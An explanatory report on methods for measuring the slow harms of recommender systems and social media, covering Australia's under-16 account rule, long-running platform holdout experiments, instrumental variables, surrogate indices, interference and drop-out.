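Since 10 December 2025, Australia has required ten platforms, including TikTok, Instagram and YouTube, to take reasonable steps to stop people under 16 from holding accounts. Companies can be fined up to A$49.5 million, but teenagers face no penalty.

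*Assessing early effects of Australia's Social Media Minimum Age Act* (Barnes, Hall and colleagues, 2026) used a regression discontinuity design to measure the Act's effect after three months. The researchers followed up 408 teenagers, but the analysis could use only those close to 16, which for daily use of social media left 49 below the cut-off and 38 above it. The estimated gap was 5 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 92 points in one direction to 83 in the other. Since the largest possible gap is 100 points, the interval excludes almost no possible result. Barnes and colleagues had planned the study to detect a very large effect, a difference between 90% and 45%.

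Other things also change at 16. In most Australian states, it is the age of consent and the age when people can start learning to drive, and some teenagers leave school. The study also found a jump in socioeconomic status at the cut-off, which is one of the warning signs.

The changes over time in the same study suggest that the rule may have had some effect. Daily use of social media fell from 78% to 69% among 14- and 15-year-olds but rose from 80% to 89% among those aged 16 or over, a difference of 18 percentage points between the two changes. The effect should be at least as large on the restricted platforms. But daily use of those platforms fell from 77% to 65% in the younger group and from 89% to 85% in the older one, a difference of only 8 points, which suggests that chance accounts for part of the 18 points.

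Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety, is running a larger evaluation. Its *Early days, early insights* (2026) covers 803 children aged 10 to 15, surveyed shortly before the rule took effect and again about three months afterwards. The share with an account on a restricted platform fell from 52.4% to 42.1%, while the share who had used such a platform in the past four weeks fell only from 85.9% to 81.5%. Most children reported little or no change in their wellbeing.

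This analysis excludes everyone aged 16 or over, so it has no comparison group and cannot separate the rule's effect from the effects of growing older or the time of year. The first survey also came after a national publicity campaign, when some families may already have changed their behaviour. Because use fell so little, the wellbeing results provide very little evidence about whether social media is harmful.

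More recent data are consistent with this. Xinhua's *Australian teens report little change in social media use after under-16 ban* (2026) describes a July 2026 survey in which 105 of 136 teenagers aged 14 and 15 had kept or created an account. Their daily use was similar to that of a group surveyed in early 2024.

### What evasion does to the estimate

Bursztyn, Duckworth and colleagues (2026), in *Why Bans Fail*, surveyed 507 Australians aged 14 to 18 in March and April 2026. Among 14- and 15-year-olds, 63.8% had used a banned platform in the past week, compared with 87.1% of those aged 16 to 18. Assuming that the younger group would have matched the older one without the ban, they estimated that about 27% had complied (1 − 63.8/87.1). Teenagers were probably not hiding their use, because a survey method that conceals each person's answer gave almost the same figure, 64.5%. Bursztyn runs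 a company that develops digital wellness tools, in which Duckworth holds equity.

Evasion dilutes the average effect of the rule, just as non-users dilute an intention-to-treat effect. If giving up the platforms improves a teenager's mood by 0.10 standard deviations but only 27% of users give them up, the average improvement is 0.027 standard deviations. Researchers would need about 14 times as many participants to detect that effect as with full compliance (1/0.27²).

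In principle, researchers can recover the effect on those who complied by dividing the average effect by the compliance rate, which turns 0.027 back into 0.10. However, the compliance rate is uncertain. Bursztyn and colleagues get 35% instead of 27% when they use American teenagers of the same age as the comparison. Their figures by age also suggest that compliance close to the cut-off may be much lower. Use of the banned platforms was 57% at 14, 68% at 15, 81% at 16, 87% at 17 and 91% at 18. The rise from 15 to 16, where the rule stops applying, was only slightly larger than the rise from 14 to 15, so a gradual increase with age could explain most of it.

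The answer also depends on what counts as complying. In the eSafety survey, account ownership fell by 10.3 percentage points but use by only 4.4. If the average child's mood had improved by 0.01 standard deviations, the improvement would be about 0.10 for each child who lost an account, or 0.23 for each child who stopped using the platforms. A child without an account can still watch videos signed out or on a parent's account, and the platform can still recommend more.

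Dividing by the compliance rate also assumes that the rule affects only those who comply. That is unlikely, because teenagers who keep their accounts may find that their friends have left. Among the banned teenagers surveyed by Bursztyn and colleagues, 80.9% of those who believed that more of their close friends still used the platforms had used one themselves, compared with 36.5% of those who believed that fewer did. This could also be because similar people become friends. Those who complied may also be atypical, since teenagers saw them as less popular. And because the rule covers ten platforms at once, researchers cannot tell from its effect which of them does harm.

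Evasion can make the records less accurate too. Of the children who explained how they had kept their accounts, 37.1% said they had listed their age as 16 or over. A researcher who relied on the ages in a platform's logs would put those children on the wrong side of the cut-off. Parents also became a less reliable source, as the share who did not know that their child had recently used social media rose from 23.3% to 33.3%.

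### Why an age limit is a poor test of slow harm

Even if nobody evaded the rule, comparing teenagers just below and just above 16 would reveal little about slow harm, because they have had almost the same lifetime exposure. Someone who first gets access at 16 has had only nine weeks of it by 16 years and two months. In the earlier model of body weight, where 98% of the effect carries over each week, nine weeks of exposure produces about a sixth of the long-run effect. The design is better suited to outcomes that respond at once, such as time spent on the platforms.

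Researchers could study cumulative harm by comparing children who were different ages when the rule began. Someone who was 10 in December 2025 faces up to six years of restriction, while someone who was 15 faces a year at most. But the length of restriction changes gradually with date of birth, so there is no sudden jump to measure, and children born years apart differ in other ways.

Bursztyn and colleagues discuss limits based on school grade as an alternative policy. Under such a limit, children born a day apart, on either side of the school-entry date, could gain access a year apart. But they would also be in different school years, which could itself affect their mood.

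Barnes and colleagues planned another survey for December 2026 and warn that the full effects of the rule may not be evident for a decade. eSafety will follow its participants until late 2027, collecting some of the data through smartphone tracking.

### Changes on a known date

When a rule or an algorithm changes for everyone at once, researchers can compare the outcome with its own earlier trend. This is an interrupted time series, which in its simplest form is a regression:

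outcome = starting level + old trend × time + jump + change in trend × time since the change + error

A slow harm would appear mainly as a change in trend after the date of the change, rather than as a jump. If a new ranking added 5 grams a week to customers' average weight, nobody could see a jump in the first week, but after a year the average would be 260 grams above the old trend. Slow harms are harder to measure this way than sudden ones because the method assumes that the old trend would have continued, which becomes less certain as time passes.

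London's transport authority banned advertisements for food high in fat, salt or sugar from its network in February 2019. Yau, Berger and colleagues (2022) compared the weekly shopping of 977 households in London with that of 993 in the north of England, which had no such ban. After the ban, the London households bought about 1,000 kcal a week less of these products than expected, a reduction of 6.7% (95% interval 3.2% to 10.1%).

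The comparison with the north still assumes that London and the north would have followed parallel trends without the ban. Britain, for example, was due to leave the European Union a month after the ban began. If northern households stockpiled more food than Londoners did, the ban would look more effective than it was.

In a household of 2.5 people, the estimated reduction of 1,000 kcal a week is about 57 kcal per person per day. By Hall and colleagues' rule of thumb, a lasting cut of that size would eventually reduce a person's weight by more than two kilos. That seems a lot for a restriction on advertising, so either people replaced some of the calories with other food or the estimate is too high.

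When no single region makes a good comparison, researchers can construct a synthetic control, a weighted average of several unaffected places that closely matches the affected place before the change. Suppose that a delivery app changes its ranking in one city, where people had been buying 2,000 kcal of takeaway food a week. In two other cities, the figures were 1,800 and 2,300 kcal. Weighting these cities at 60% and 40% gives a synthetic city with 2,000 kcal. If the two cities later reach 1,850 and 2,350 kcal, the synthetic city reaches 2,050. If the real city reaches 2,150, the estimated effect of the new ranking is an extra 100 kcal a week.

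The synthetic city should match the real one over a long period, since almost any mixture can match at a single date. Researchers then repeat the calculation for each unaffected city, as if it had changed its ranking. If several of them show gaps of 100 kcal, the result could easily be due to chance. An interrupted time series has probably failed if the trend bends before the change, or if breaks of the same size appear on dates when nothing happened.

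Both methods could measure the effects of changes to a feed, but companies rarely make one isolated change on one date. Facebook announced in January 2018 that, over several months, it would start showing people more posts from friends and family and fewer from businesses and publishers. Users' behaviour may therefore have shifted gradually, with no clear date to analyse. If a company changes its feed worldwide, researchers also have no unaffected countries to use for a synthetic control.

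Researchers would learn more if companies published the date and location of each major ranking change and introduced it in some countries before others. They would also need to know what else changed at the same time. If a delivery app introduces a new ranking in the same week as free delivery, no analysis of the dates can separate their effects.

### Instrumental variables

Researchers can also look for something that changes people's exposure but has no other connection with the outcome. This is an instrumental variable, or instrument. In its simplest form, the calculation is:

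effect of exposure = difference in outcome between groups / difference in exposure between groups

In an instrumental-variable analysis, researchers compare groups of people with different values of the instrument. They divide the difference in the groups' outcomes by the difference in their exposure to the recommender. Dividing by the compliance rate in Australia is the same calculation, with the age rule as the instrument.

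Allcott, Diamond and colleagues used an instrument based on American grocery chains. Each chain operates only in some regions and has a cost advantage in certain types of food. If a chain that sells fruit cheaply is common in one region, fruit may be cheaper there for reasons unrelated to how much local people like it. This helps to separate the effect of prices from that of tastes. The method would fail if chains had expanded mainly into regions where people already liked the food they sell cheaply. Using a model of what households buy, the researchers estimated in a 2018 draft that giving poor households the same products and prices as rich ones would reduce nutritional inequality by only 9%.

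Researchers have used the layout of old telephone networks to study the effects of internet access. Early German broadband ran over copper telephone lines and did not work well over long distances, so homes about 4.2 km or more from an exchange often could not get it. Telephone engineers had chosen the sites of the exchanges decades earlier, for reasons unrelated to the internet. *Broadband internet, digital temptations, and sleep* (Billari, Giuntella and Stella, 2018) used such differences and found that broadband access made people sleep less.

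Such an instrument rarely isolates the effect of one platform, because broadband brings games, films, shopping, remote work and every social network at the same time. In an invented example, 60% of homes near an exchange have broadband, compared with 40% of homes farther away, and people near the exchange sleep three minutes less. The estimated effect of broadband is 3/0.20, or 15 minutes of lost sleep. If the share of people who use a particular video app is also 10 percentage points higher near the exchange, dividing by 0.10 instead would suggest that using the app reduces sleep by 30 minutes, but this wrongly attributes the effects of everything else people do online to the app.

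Researchers can't detect this mistake from the formula alone, so they have to rule out other routes from the instrument to the outcome by argument and indirect checks. For example, if people near an exchange already slept less before broadband existed, the instrument is not valid. An absurdly large estimate is another bad sign. If app use differed by only one percentage point, the same calculation would give a loss of five hours of sleep a night.

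Some instruments affect only one app. For example, a mobile operator might stop charging for the data that one video app uses, making it cheaper for its customers to watch. But the estimate would still measure the effect of the whole app, including its videos and social features. To isolate the recommender's effect, researchers need an instrument that changes only the ranking.

### Why opting out is not an experiment

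Some apps let users switch off personalised recommendations, and EU law requires the largest platforms to offer this choice. Comparing users of the same app who switch them off with those who don't may mislead, because users choose their own group and their reasons may be related to the outcome.

Suppose personalised ranking has no effect on sleep, but people who sleep badly are more likely to switch it off. If those who switch it off average 6.5 hours a night and everyone else averages 7, comparing the two groups would suggest that personalisation adds half an hour of sleep. Comparing the sleep of people who switched it off before and after the change could produce the opposite error. Many would have switched it off during an unusually bad week, and their sleep would probably have improved afterwards anyway, so switching off personalisation would appear to help.

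Adjusting for age, past use and earlier sleep would reduce these errors. But the logs don't record why someone changed the setting, and someone who changed it may also have started leaving their phone outside the bedroom.

The option becomes much more useful if the company invites a random selection of users to try the non-personalised feed, because the invitation can then serve as an instrument. If 12% of invited users switch, compared with 2% of the others, and invited users sleep an average of one minute more, the estimated effect of switching is 1/0.10, or 10 minutes, for people who switched because they were invited. The invitation must affect sleep only through switching, so it should not mention bedtime.

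## Randomised experiments and long-term holdout groups

Randomly inviting users to change a setting is a small experiment, but a company can also randomly assign the feed itself. With enough people, those who get the new feed and those who keep the old one will be nearly the same on average in their tastes, working hours, health and characteristics that nobody measured. Any later difference between the groups comes from the feed or from chance, so researchers don't have to assume parallel trends.

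*Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports the conclusions of a workshop with 26 experts from 15 platforms and four universities. Platforms with over ten million monthly users run at least 10,000 experiments a year, and a typical experiment lasts between three days and three months. At least seven platforms have tested a single feature for more than three months.

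Even long experiments rarely measure harm. The workshop's standard problem, for example, was to predict a platform's number of daily users six months later from a week of clicks, likes and visits. Most experiments also randomise individuals rather than whole towns or schools, so they miss much of what happens when everyone around a person uses the same feed.

### Removing a platform, changing its feed or keeping an old version

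In a deactivation experiment, researchers pay randomly chosen people to leave a platform for a while, which measures the effect of the whole platform. A feed experiment keeps people on the platform but changes what they see or in what order, so it comes much closer to isolating the recommender's effect. In a holdout experiment, a random group stays on an older version while everyone else gets the updates.

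A holdout group measures only the effect of changes made to the recommender since the group was set up. If a delivery app's 2024 ranking added 300 grams to customers' average weight and later updates added another 100, comparing customers with a holdout group kept on the 2024 version would show only the 100 grams, while comparing them with a group whose app listed restaurants by distance would show all 400.

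### A sleep reminder that increased late-night use

In spring 2022, one of China's largest short-video platforms ran a campaign against late-night use. Twenty-eight celebrities recorded friendly videos, mostly under thirty seconds long, telling viewers it was time to sleep. Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026), in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, found that the campaign increased late-night use.

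The platform randomly assigned 10% of its users to a treatment group. Between 1 and 5 a.m., the ranking software made reminder videos more likely to appear for these users by adding a fixed amount to the videos' scores. The boost stopped after a user had received one reminder, so each person received at most one boosted video during the eight-day campaign. The app recommended about 3,200 videos to the average user in that time.

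Luo and colleagues analysed 100,000 users from each group. About 18% of the treatment group received a reminder, compared with 2% of the control group. During the campaign, the treatment group used the app 14.75% more than the control group between 1 and 5 a.m. and 2.18% more overall. Users spent an average of about 1.8 hours a day on the app, so the overall increase was a little over two minutes a day.

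The treatment group continued to use the app more than the control group after the campaign ended. The table shows the difference, with 95% intervals calculated from the published standard errors. The figures for the campaign differ slightly from those above because they come from a separate analysis of weekly totals.

| Period | Extra use, 1 to 5 a.m. | Extra use overall |
|---|---|---|
| Campaign | 13.8% (12.0 to 15.6) | 2.1% (1.2 to 2.9) |
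| 1 week later | 6.9% (5.1 to 8.8) | 0.9% (0.0 to 1.7) |
| 4 weeks later | 4.9% (3.2 to 6.7) | 0.9% (0.0 to 1.9) |
| 8 weeks later | 3.6% (1.8 to 5.4) | 0.4% (−0.6 to 1.3) |

The lasting increase in late-night use is clear, but the lasting increase in total use could be close to zero. Luo and colleagues did not measure sleep, but more viewing at 3 a.m. seems unlikely to improve it.

The effect is surprisingly large. Only about 16% of the treatment group saw a reminder because of the boost. If the whole effect came from them, their late-night use rose by 93% during the campaign. One short video is unlikely to have caused that unless something amplified its effect.

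### Did the users retrain the recommender?

Luo and colleagues think the recommender itself amplified the campaign's effect. Before the campaign, it rarely showed celebrity videos to users it rated as uninterested, so it collected little data that could correct a wrong rating. The boost showed some of these users a celebrity video, and many responded well. At the next update, the system used their responses to change what it recommended, and the new recommendations kept them watching after the campaign ended. A test that ended at the first update would have missed this part of the effect.

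They support this account with changes in what the app recommended. In the eight weeks after the campaign, games' share of recommendations was 3.9% higher in the treatment group than in the control group (about 4.07% of the feed, compared with 3.92%). The shares for anime and sports were 2.5% and 1.3% higher, while those for books and cars were 2.4% and 1.8% lower. The categories that gained most were generally those that fans of celebrity videos had already been seeing more of.

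Two findings count against the alternative explanation that the videos worked as advertisements for celebrity content, raising general enthusiasm for celebrities or for the platform. Users became more likely to watch the videos that the app recommended, but this happened across almost all categories, with no clear link to celebrity content. Viewing of live streams, which the short-video recommender does not select, did not change.

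Other evidence is weaker than it first appears. Luo and colleagues expected the largest change among users who had previously seen a moderate amount of celebrity content, because the system had most to learn about them. The estimates follow that pattern, but the differences between these users and the others are not statistically significant. Celebrity videos gained only 0.6% after the campaign, much less than games, which is odd if the system had mainly learned that users were interested in celebrities.

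Habit could also explain much of the result. Someone who stayed up late during the campaign may have found it easier to do so again. The recommender takes the time of day into account, so extra viewing at night may alone have changed the mix of videos in the feed, rather than the mix causing the extra viewing. The published checks compare the two groups' characteristics and time on the app before the campaign, but not the content of their feeds.

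The platform could determine whether retraining kept late-night use high by repeating the experiment and leaving the responses of half the treated users to the reminders out of the training data. If late-night use stayed high only among users whose responses were included, retraining would be the cause. For now, the experiment is strong evidence that a brief change to a feed can affect behaviour for weeks, and moderate evidence that retraining was the reason.

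### Switching X's algorithm on and off

If a feed changes people in a lasting way, switching it off may not reverse the effect. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) reports signs of this from an experiment run without X's involvement in the summer of 2023. X users could choose between an algorithmic feed, which included posts from accounts they didn't follow, and a chronological feed of posts from accounts they did follow. The researchers paid American users to stay on a randomly assigned feed for about seven weeks, and 4,965 of them completed the final survey.

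Before the experiment, 76% of participants used the algorithmic feed and 24% used the chronological one. Gauthier and colleagues could therefore measure the effects of switching the algorithm on for one group and off for the other. Switching it on moved opinions about policy and current events in a conservative direction by 0.12 standard deviations (95% interval 0.04 to 0.21). Switching it off changed them by 0.02, which was not statistically significant. The published p-value implies an interval of about −0.03 to 0.06, which excludes a 0.12 shift in the opposite direction.

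The accounts people followed may explain the difference. Users who switched to the algorithmic feed began to follow more conservative political activists. By the end, the share of posts from conservative accounts in their chronological feeds was 9 percentage points higher than among users who had stayed on the chronological feed throughout. Switching back would therefore not have restored their old feed. This comparison relies on the 599 participants who ran a browser extension at the end, only some of whom had started on the chronological feed.

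The experiment did not switch the algorithm on and then off for the same people, so it does not prove that the effect is irreversible. People who had chosen the chronological feed were slightly older and better educated than the rest, and may have differed in ways the survey did not measure, such as a stronger wish to control what they see. Weighting the two groups to match on demographics did not remove the asymmetry, but unmeasured traits could still explain some of it. Randomly returning half of the newly switched users to the chronological feed after seven weeks would have directly tested whether the effect is reversible.

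Neither switch had a significant effect on wellbeing, loyalty to a party or dislike of the other party's supporters. Seven weeks may be too short for any of these to change much.

### Facebook, Instagram and reranked feeds

During the 2020 American election, academics working with Meta moved Facebook and Instagram users from the algorithmic feed to a chronological one. According to Gauthier and colleagues, the switch changed the political content they saw and reduced their use of the platforms, but had no detectable effect on polarisation or political attitudes.

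The Facebook experiment only tested switching the algorithm off, which had no detectable effect on attitudes on X either. Facebook's users had spent years with ranked feeds before 2020, and those feeds may already have shaped their friends, groups and opinions. Many people took the null result as evidence that the algorithm had no political influence, but it could also mean that the algorithm's influence persisted after it was switched off.

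Leaving Facebook has had some political effects in deactivation experiments. Gauthier and colleagues report that leaving in 2018 reduced polarisation. Leaving before the 2020 election reduced self-reported support for Donald Trump, though that result missed the threshold the researchers had set in advance. The difference from the feed experiment could be explained by the influence of the accounts people follow, because leaving cuts off their posts, while a chronological feed keeps showing them.

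A chronological feed also changes many things at once. On X, it contained more news from traditional media, less entertainment and posts that were far less popular than those in the algorithmic feed. The effects of some of these changes could cancel each other out. Piccardi and colleagues made a narrower change in an independent experiment published in 2025, using a browser extension to move posts that expressed partisan hostility or anti-democratic attitudes up or down in X's algorithmic feed. Gauthier and colleagues note that this affected how people felt about the opposing party, while the chronological feeds on Meta's platforms and X had not.

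Li, Chhabra and Wojcieszak presented a tool in 2026 that reranks YouTube's recommendations in a similar way. They tested it only on automated accounts, but researchers could give such a tool to volunteers for a year and record their sleep or mood without needing the platform's permission.

### Three days of online lunch orders

Most experiments with online menus, including the British trial with a simulated delivery app, test a single order, although people order food repeatedly. Preiner, Peer and Lotan (2026), in *Beyond one-shot nudges*, asked 154 adults in Israel to choose lunch on a mock delivery platform on three consecutive days. For one group, two-thirds of the main and side dishes were healthy, instead of one-third. Another group saw the healthy share of their basket whenever they added or removed an item. A third group had both changes, and a control group had neither. All four groups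 saw labels on healthy items.

The healthiness of the orders, scored from 3 to 12, rose in every group on the second day. On the third day, it fell by 12.7% in the control group and by 7.1% in the group that saw only the feedback, but rose slightly in the other two. The group with both changes scored 24% higher than the control group that day, with most of the difference coming from side dishes and drinks. In the group with both changes, 66% chose a healthy main dish, compared with 58% of the control group.

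There is only weak evidence that the effect of the combined approach lasts while that of feedback alone wears off. Each group had only about 40 people, neither fall was statistically significant, and an overall test did not show that the groups changed differently over time. Nobody paid for or ate the food, and three days is too short to learn whether a new habit forms. Preiner and colleagues also changed which dishes were on the menu rather than how a recommender ranked them.

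The study shows why a control group needs to run as long as the treatment. On the third day, orders in the combined group were 37% healthier than the control group's orders on the first day. About a third of that gap disappears when both groups are compared on the same day, because the control group had also changed. Over a year on a real app, seasons, prices and new restaurants could cause much larger shifts.

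### Experiments that last for years

In one of the best published examples of a long industry experiment, the American internet radio service Pandora varied the number of advertisements that interrupted the music between June 2014 and April 2016. According to *Measuring Consumer Sensitivity to Audio Advertising* (Goli, Huang and colleagues, 2024), almost 35 million listeners took part. Nine groups, each with 1% of all listeners, heard different amounts of advertising, and another 10% heard the usual amount. The group with the most advertisements heard 84% more per hour than the group with the fewest.

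Pandora's software calculated each person's group from their user ID, so people stayed in the same group for all 21 months. New listeners joined the groups in the same proportions. This system is all a company needs to keep a long comparison going, and it lets researchers study both recent arrivals and people with long exposure.

In the final month, each extra advertisement per hour reduced listening by 2.1% (95% interval 1.9% to 2.3%). The effect had grown for 12 to 15 months before levelling off, much as in the stock model of accumulating harm. A 10% increase in advertising reduced listening by about 0.2% after one month and 0.7% by the end, so a one-month test would have found less than a third of the long-run effect, even with 35 million people.

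The time an effect takes to settle also depends on the outcome being measured. In a later Pandora experiment, Goli, Reiley and Zhang (2025) varied advertising for more than seven million users over 18 months. The effect on listening took over a year to stabilise, but the effect on paid subscriptions took less than six months. Researchers therefore can't use how quickly clicks respond to decide how long to wait for changes in sleep or weight.

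The first experiment also provided a rare test of methods that don't use randomisation. Goli and colleagues analysed the same listeners with several such methods, including instrumental variables based on how much advertisers wanted to reach people in different cities and age groups. Even with millions of observations and a plausible instrument, the estimates were often biased and sometimes had the wrong sign. For example, they indicated that more advertising reduced paid subscriptions, when it actually increased them.

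Facebook kept an even longer experiment running. From 2013, it withheld main-feed advertisements from a random 0.5% of users, also selected by user ID. In 2022, Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues used this experiment to measure how much people valued Facebook (*The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads*, 2025). They offered 53,083 users different amounts of money to leave for a month. The median user wanted $31.95 in the group without advertisements and $31.04 in the group with them, a difference that was not statistically significant. The researchers could have used the same survey to ask about sleep or mood.

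### Holdouts for ranking systems

Both of these experiments tested advertising, but companies have also kept holdout groups to test ranking. Sigerson and colleagues describe a random group of Facebook users whose feeds lacked some of the "quality terms" in the ranking formula. The most important of these terms demoted clickbait and websites that exist mainly to show advertisements. After one month, these users were more active than other users by most measures and saw about 0.4% more posts, but after two years they were less active.

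YouTube had a similar result when it demoted videos that it classified as "trashy" or tabloid-style. Viewing time was 0.5% lower than in the holdout group after three weeks but higher after three months. In both cases, a company that relied on the short test would have concluded that low-quality content was good for business.

The experts at the workshop regard such reversals as rare. Microsoft reported that it could not find an experiment in which a significant result later became significant in the opposite direction. But the main exceptions the experts listed include changes to content quality, which are among the changes most likely to affect users' health or mood. Their judgement also concerns business outcomes such as visits and viewing time, and an increase in viewing time could be harmful even if it never reverses.

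To measure the combined effect of many small updates, a company needs a universal holdout, a group of users who receive none of them. This is harder than withholding one feature because engineers have to keep old software working, and users in the holdout miss improvements. Engineers also have to keep training the old ranking model on new restaurants or videos, or it will get worse for reasons unrelated to its design. If they train it on everyone's behaviour, its rankings will reflect some of the new system's influence. Training it only on the holdout group's behaviour avoids this but leaves much less data.

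A company can rotate users through the holdout every few months to share the inconvenience, but then nobody would stay on the old version long enough for the experiment to detect slow harm. It would be better to keep the same people in the group for years and let them leave if they ask. Companies decide whether to do this, unless a court requires it.

### Predicting a long-term effect from early measures

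Few companies will wait three years for the result of each test. They could instead use surrogate outcomes, such as purchases in the first few weeks. Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2019), in *The Surrogate Index*, proposed a way to combine several early measures into one prediction. Researchers start with older records of people whose early measures and long-term outcomes are both known. They use these records to calculate an index for everyone in the new experiment, then compare the two groups:

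surrogate index = average long-term outcome of people in the older records with the same early measures and background

estimated long-term effect = average index in the treatment group − average index in the control group

Athey and colleagues tested the method on a job-training programme in California. Employment data from the first six quarters would have been enough to estimate the programme's effect on employment over nine years. The standard error would have been 35% smaller than with all nine years of data.

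For a delivery app, the early measure might be the number of takeaway orders in the first six weeks. Suppose that, in older records, people who ordered once more a month than others gained 300 grams more over three years. If a new ranking leads to half an extra order a month, the predicted effect is an extra 150 grams over three years.

*The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) sets out three assumptions that must hold for the prediction to be right. Assignment in the experiment must be random, or as good as random once researchers adjust for people's background. Any effect on the long-term outcome must occur entirely through the early measures. And the relation between the early measures and the outcome must be the same in the older records as in the experiment.

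The second assumption fails if the ranking affects weight in a way that the early measures miss. A new ranking might leave the number of orders unchanged but replace noodle soup with fried chicken. An index based on the number of orders would then predict no effect. Researchers can add the energy content of each order to the index, but they can't account for effects that nobody has thought of. The third assumption could fail if customers mostly used the app for occasional treats when the older records were collected but now use it for everyday meals.

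Hidden confounders in the older records cause another problem, because the method treats a correlation as if it were an effect. If long working hours account for part of the 300 grams, for example, 150 grams is too high. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) explains how this can even produce the wrong sign, which statisticians call the surrogate paradox. A change could raise short-term engagement and make more people leave in the long term, while the index predicts that more will stay.

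Clicks are a particularly risky surrogate for wellbeing. In older records, people who click a lot may be healthier than average, perhaps because ill people use their phones less. If clicks were then used to estimate health, a feed that attracted more of them with alarming headlines would appear to improve it. In a real case, the Chinese sleep campaign, more engagement meant more viewing in the middle of the night, contrary to the campaign's aim.

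Satisfaction is a better measure, but it can mislead in the same way. Suppose users who are satisfied with a video app also tend to sleep well, because both are more common among contented people. If a new feed makes evenings more enjoyable but keeps people up half an hour later, satisfaction rises and the index predicts better sleep.

Companies have tested surrogates mainly as a guide to business decisions. *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests* (2023) compared the index with results after two months at Netflix. The two agreed about 95% of the time on whether an effect was statistically significant, but always predicting "no significant effect" would have matched the two-month results about 79% of the time. The index identified only 65% of the tests that showed a significant benefit after two months. If it missed harms at the same rate, about a third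 would go undetected. Slow harms may also take longer than two months to appear.

Sigerson and colleagues report that the simplest surrogate, the short-term effect on the long-term outcome measure itself, is often hard to beat. This works for visits or viewing time and might work for sleep, which people can record from the first night. It can't work for diabetes, and the effect on weight after six weeks would usually be too small to detect. For those outcomes, energy purchased is a more sensible surrogate than clicks, because diet has a known biological link to weight.

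The best way to validate a surrogate is to check across many past experiments whether changes that moved the early measure also moved the long-term outcome. This avoids relying on differences between people who chose their own behaviour. But it requires many long experiments, which few platforms have. None of the examples from the workshop measured health, either. A company that wants to predict slow harm would first have to run some multi-year experiments that measure it.

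### When one group affects the other

A standard comparison assumes that the treatment group does not affect the control group. Recommenders can break this assumption in several ways, a problem called interference. In the sleep experiment, the platform trained its models on data from both groups. If treated users watched more celebrity videos, the models could also have scored those videos higher for the control group. The difference between the groups would then be smaller than the campaign's true effect.

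Luo and colleagues think this bias was limited because only 10% of users were in the treatment group, the platform updated its models in batches, and each person's recommendations depended mainly on their own history. They treat their estimate as a lower bound. But an effect that is weak when 10% of users receive a change could be much stronger when everyone does, because the shared models would then learn from ten times as many treated users.

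Interference can also make an effect look too large. Suppose a delivery app's new ranking directs treated customers to a few popular restaurants, and these customers' average orders rise from 10 to 11 a month. Those restaurants and their couriers become so busy that customers in the control group give up on some orders, and their average falls from 10 to 9.5. The estimated effect is 1.5 extra orders, although treated customers made only one more. If everyone received the new ranking, the delays would affect all customers, and the increase might be less than one order.

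Social effects matter most for teenagers. If a feed keeps half of a school's pupils up late, they may message the other half, who then lose sleep too. Comparing the two halves would miss this loss. Researchers can reduce the problem by randomly assigning whole schools or towns, so that most of a person's friends have the same feed. However, assigning 40 towns provides far less information than assigning 40,000 people separately, because people in the same town share weather, prices and local events.

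A two-stage experiment can measure interference. A company could give a new feed to 10% of users in some randomly chosen cities and to 90% in others. If people who keep the old feed sleep worse in the 90% cities than in the 10% cities, the new feed is affecting people who don't have it. The company would need to train its models separately in each city, because a shared model could spread the effect from one city to another.

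Some effects appear only when a whole market changes. Brynjolfsson and colleagues point out that their comparison shows what happens if one person stops seeing advertisements, not if everyone does. Without advertising, Facebook would have less money, and businesses might change their products and prices. Similarly, restaurants might change their menus if a whole city used a healthier restaurant ranking, but not if only a few customers did.

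### When people drop out

Random assignment makes two groups comparable at the start, but they may not stay comparable if people leave. Suppose each group has 1,000 users, and a new feed lowers the mood of 100 people in the treatment group by 20 points, an average effect of 2 points across the group. If 80 of those people delete the app and the company surveys only the 920 who remain, it will find a fall of about 0.4 points. A more harmful feed may cause more of the affected users to leave, in which case the survey would miss more of the harm.

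Some people who stay in an experiment still won't answer its surveys. For its study of advertising, Facebook invited 9.6 million people to take a survey and received about 53,000 usable responses. Among people who saw the invitation, 3.1% of those in the group without advertisements completed the survey, compared with 2.4% of those in the group with them. Because the response rates differed, the respondents in the two groups may not have been comparable, even though the groups were assigned at random.

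In the X experiment, 22.7% of participants who had to switch feeds dropped out, compared with 20.9% of those who could keep their old one. Gauthier and colleagues used Lee bounds to check whether this difference could explain their results. The group that kept its feed retained 79.1% of its members and the other group 77.3%, so the surplus is about 2.3% of those who remained in the first group. Researchers remove that share of the first group, starting with the people with the highest outcomes, and recalculate the effect. They then repeat the calculation separately, removing those with the lowest outcomes instead. The true effect for people who would have stayed in either group should lie between the two results, apart from sampling error. The method assumes that having to switch made some people leave but did not make anyone stay. Gauthier and colleagues concluded that drop-out did not drive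 their findings.

Lee bounds are useful when the groups lose similar shares of people, but they become very wide when one group loses many more. It is better to keep measuring everyone, including people who have deleted the app. Pandora could do this easily because its outcome was listening, so anyone who left counted as zero. About 40% of the fall in listening came from people who had stopped using the service. But if the outcome is sleep, a video app can't record it after a person deletes the app. Researchers who study health therefore need to arrange another way to follow participants from the start, such as a phone number, a set of scales at home or permission to consult medical records.

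## Separating the recommender's effect from users' tastes and the content on offer

The attribution problem is working out how much of a harm comes from the recommender's ranking. If people with access to a delivery app gain more weight than people without it, the cause may be easier access to takeaway food, extra restaurants, friends' orders or discounts rather than the recommender. Customers' own tastes also affect what they choose, and most of the food on sale may be fattening whatever order the app lists it in.

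### Breaking a platform's effect into parts

In principle, researchers can isolate each part by comparing versions of the platform that differ in only one respect. The table gives invented figures for an average customer. Each version keeps the features of the one above it.

| Version of the app | Takeaways a year | Added by the change |
|---|---|---|
| No app | 20 | |
| Delivery from a few restaurants, listed by distance | 30 | Access: 10 |
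| Delivery from every local restaurant | 33 | Supply: 3 |
| Friends' orders visible | 35 | Social contact: 2 |
| Discounts | 39 | Prices: 4 |
| Personalised ranking instead of distance | 47 | Ranking: 8 |

The complete app adds 27 takeaways a year, and ranking seems to account for 8 of them. If the company had introduced the ranking before the discounts, however, and orders had risen only from 35 to 37, ranking would account for 2 and discounts for 10. Both calculations are correct because each feature makes the other more effective. The ranking puts discounted burgers at the top of the screen for the customers most likely to buy them. Removing only the ranking from the complete app would prevent 8 orders, and removing only the discounts would prevent 10, but removing both would prevent 12 rather than 18.

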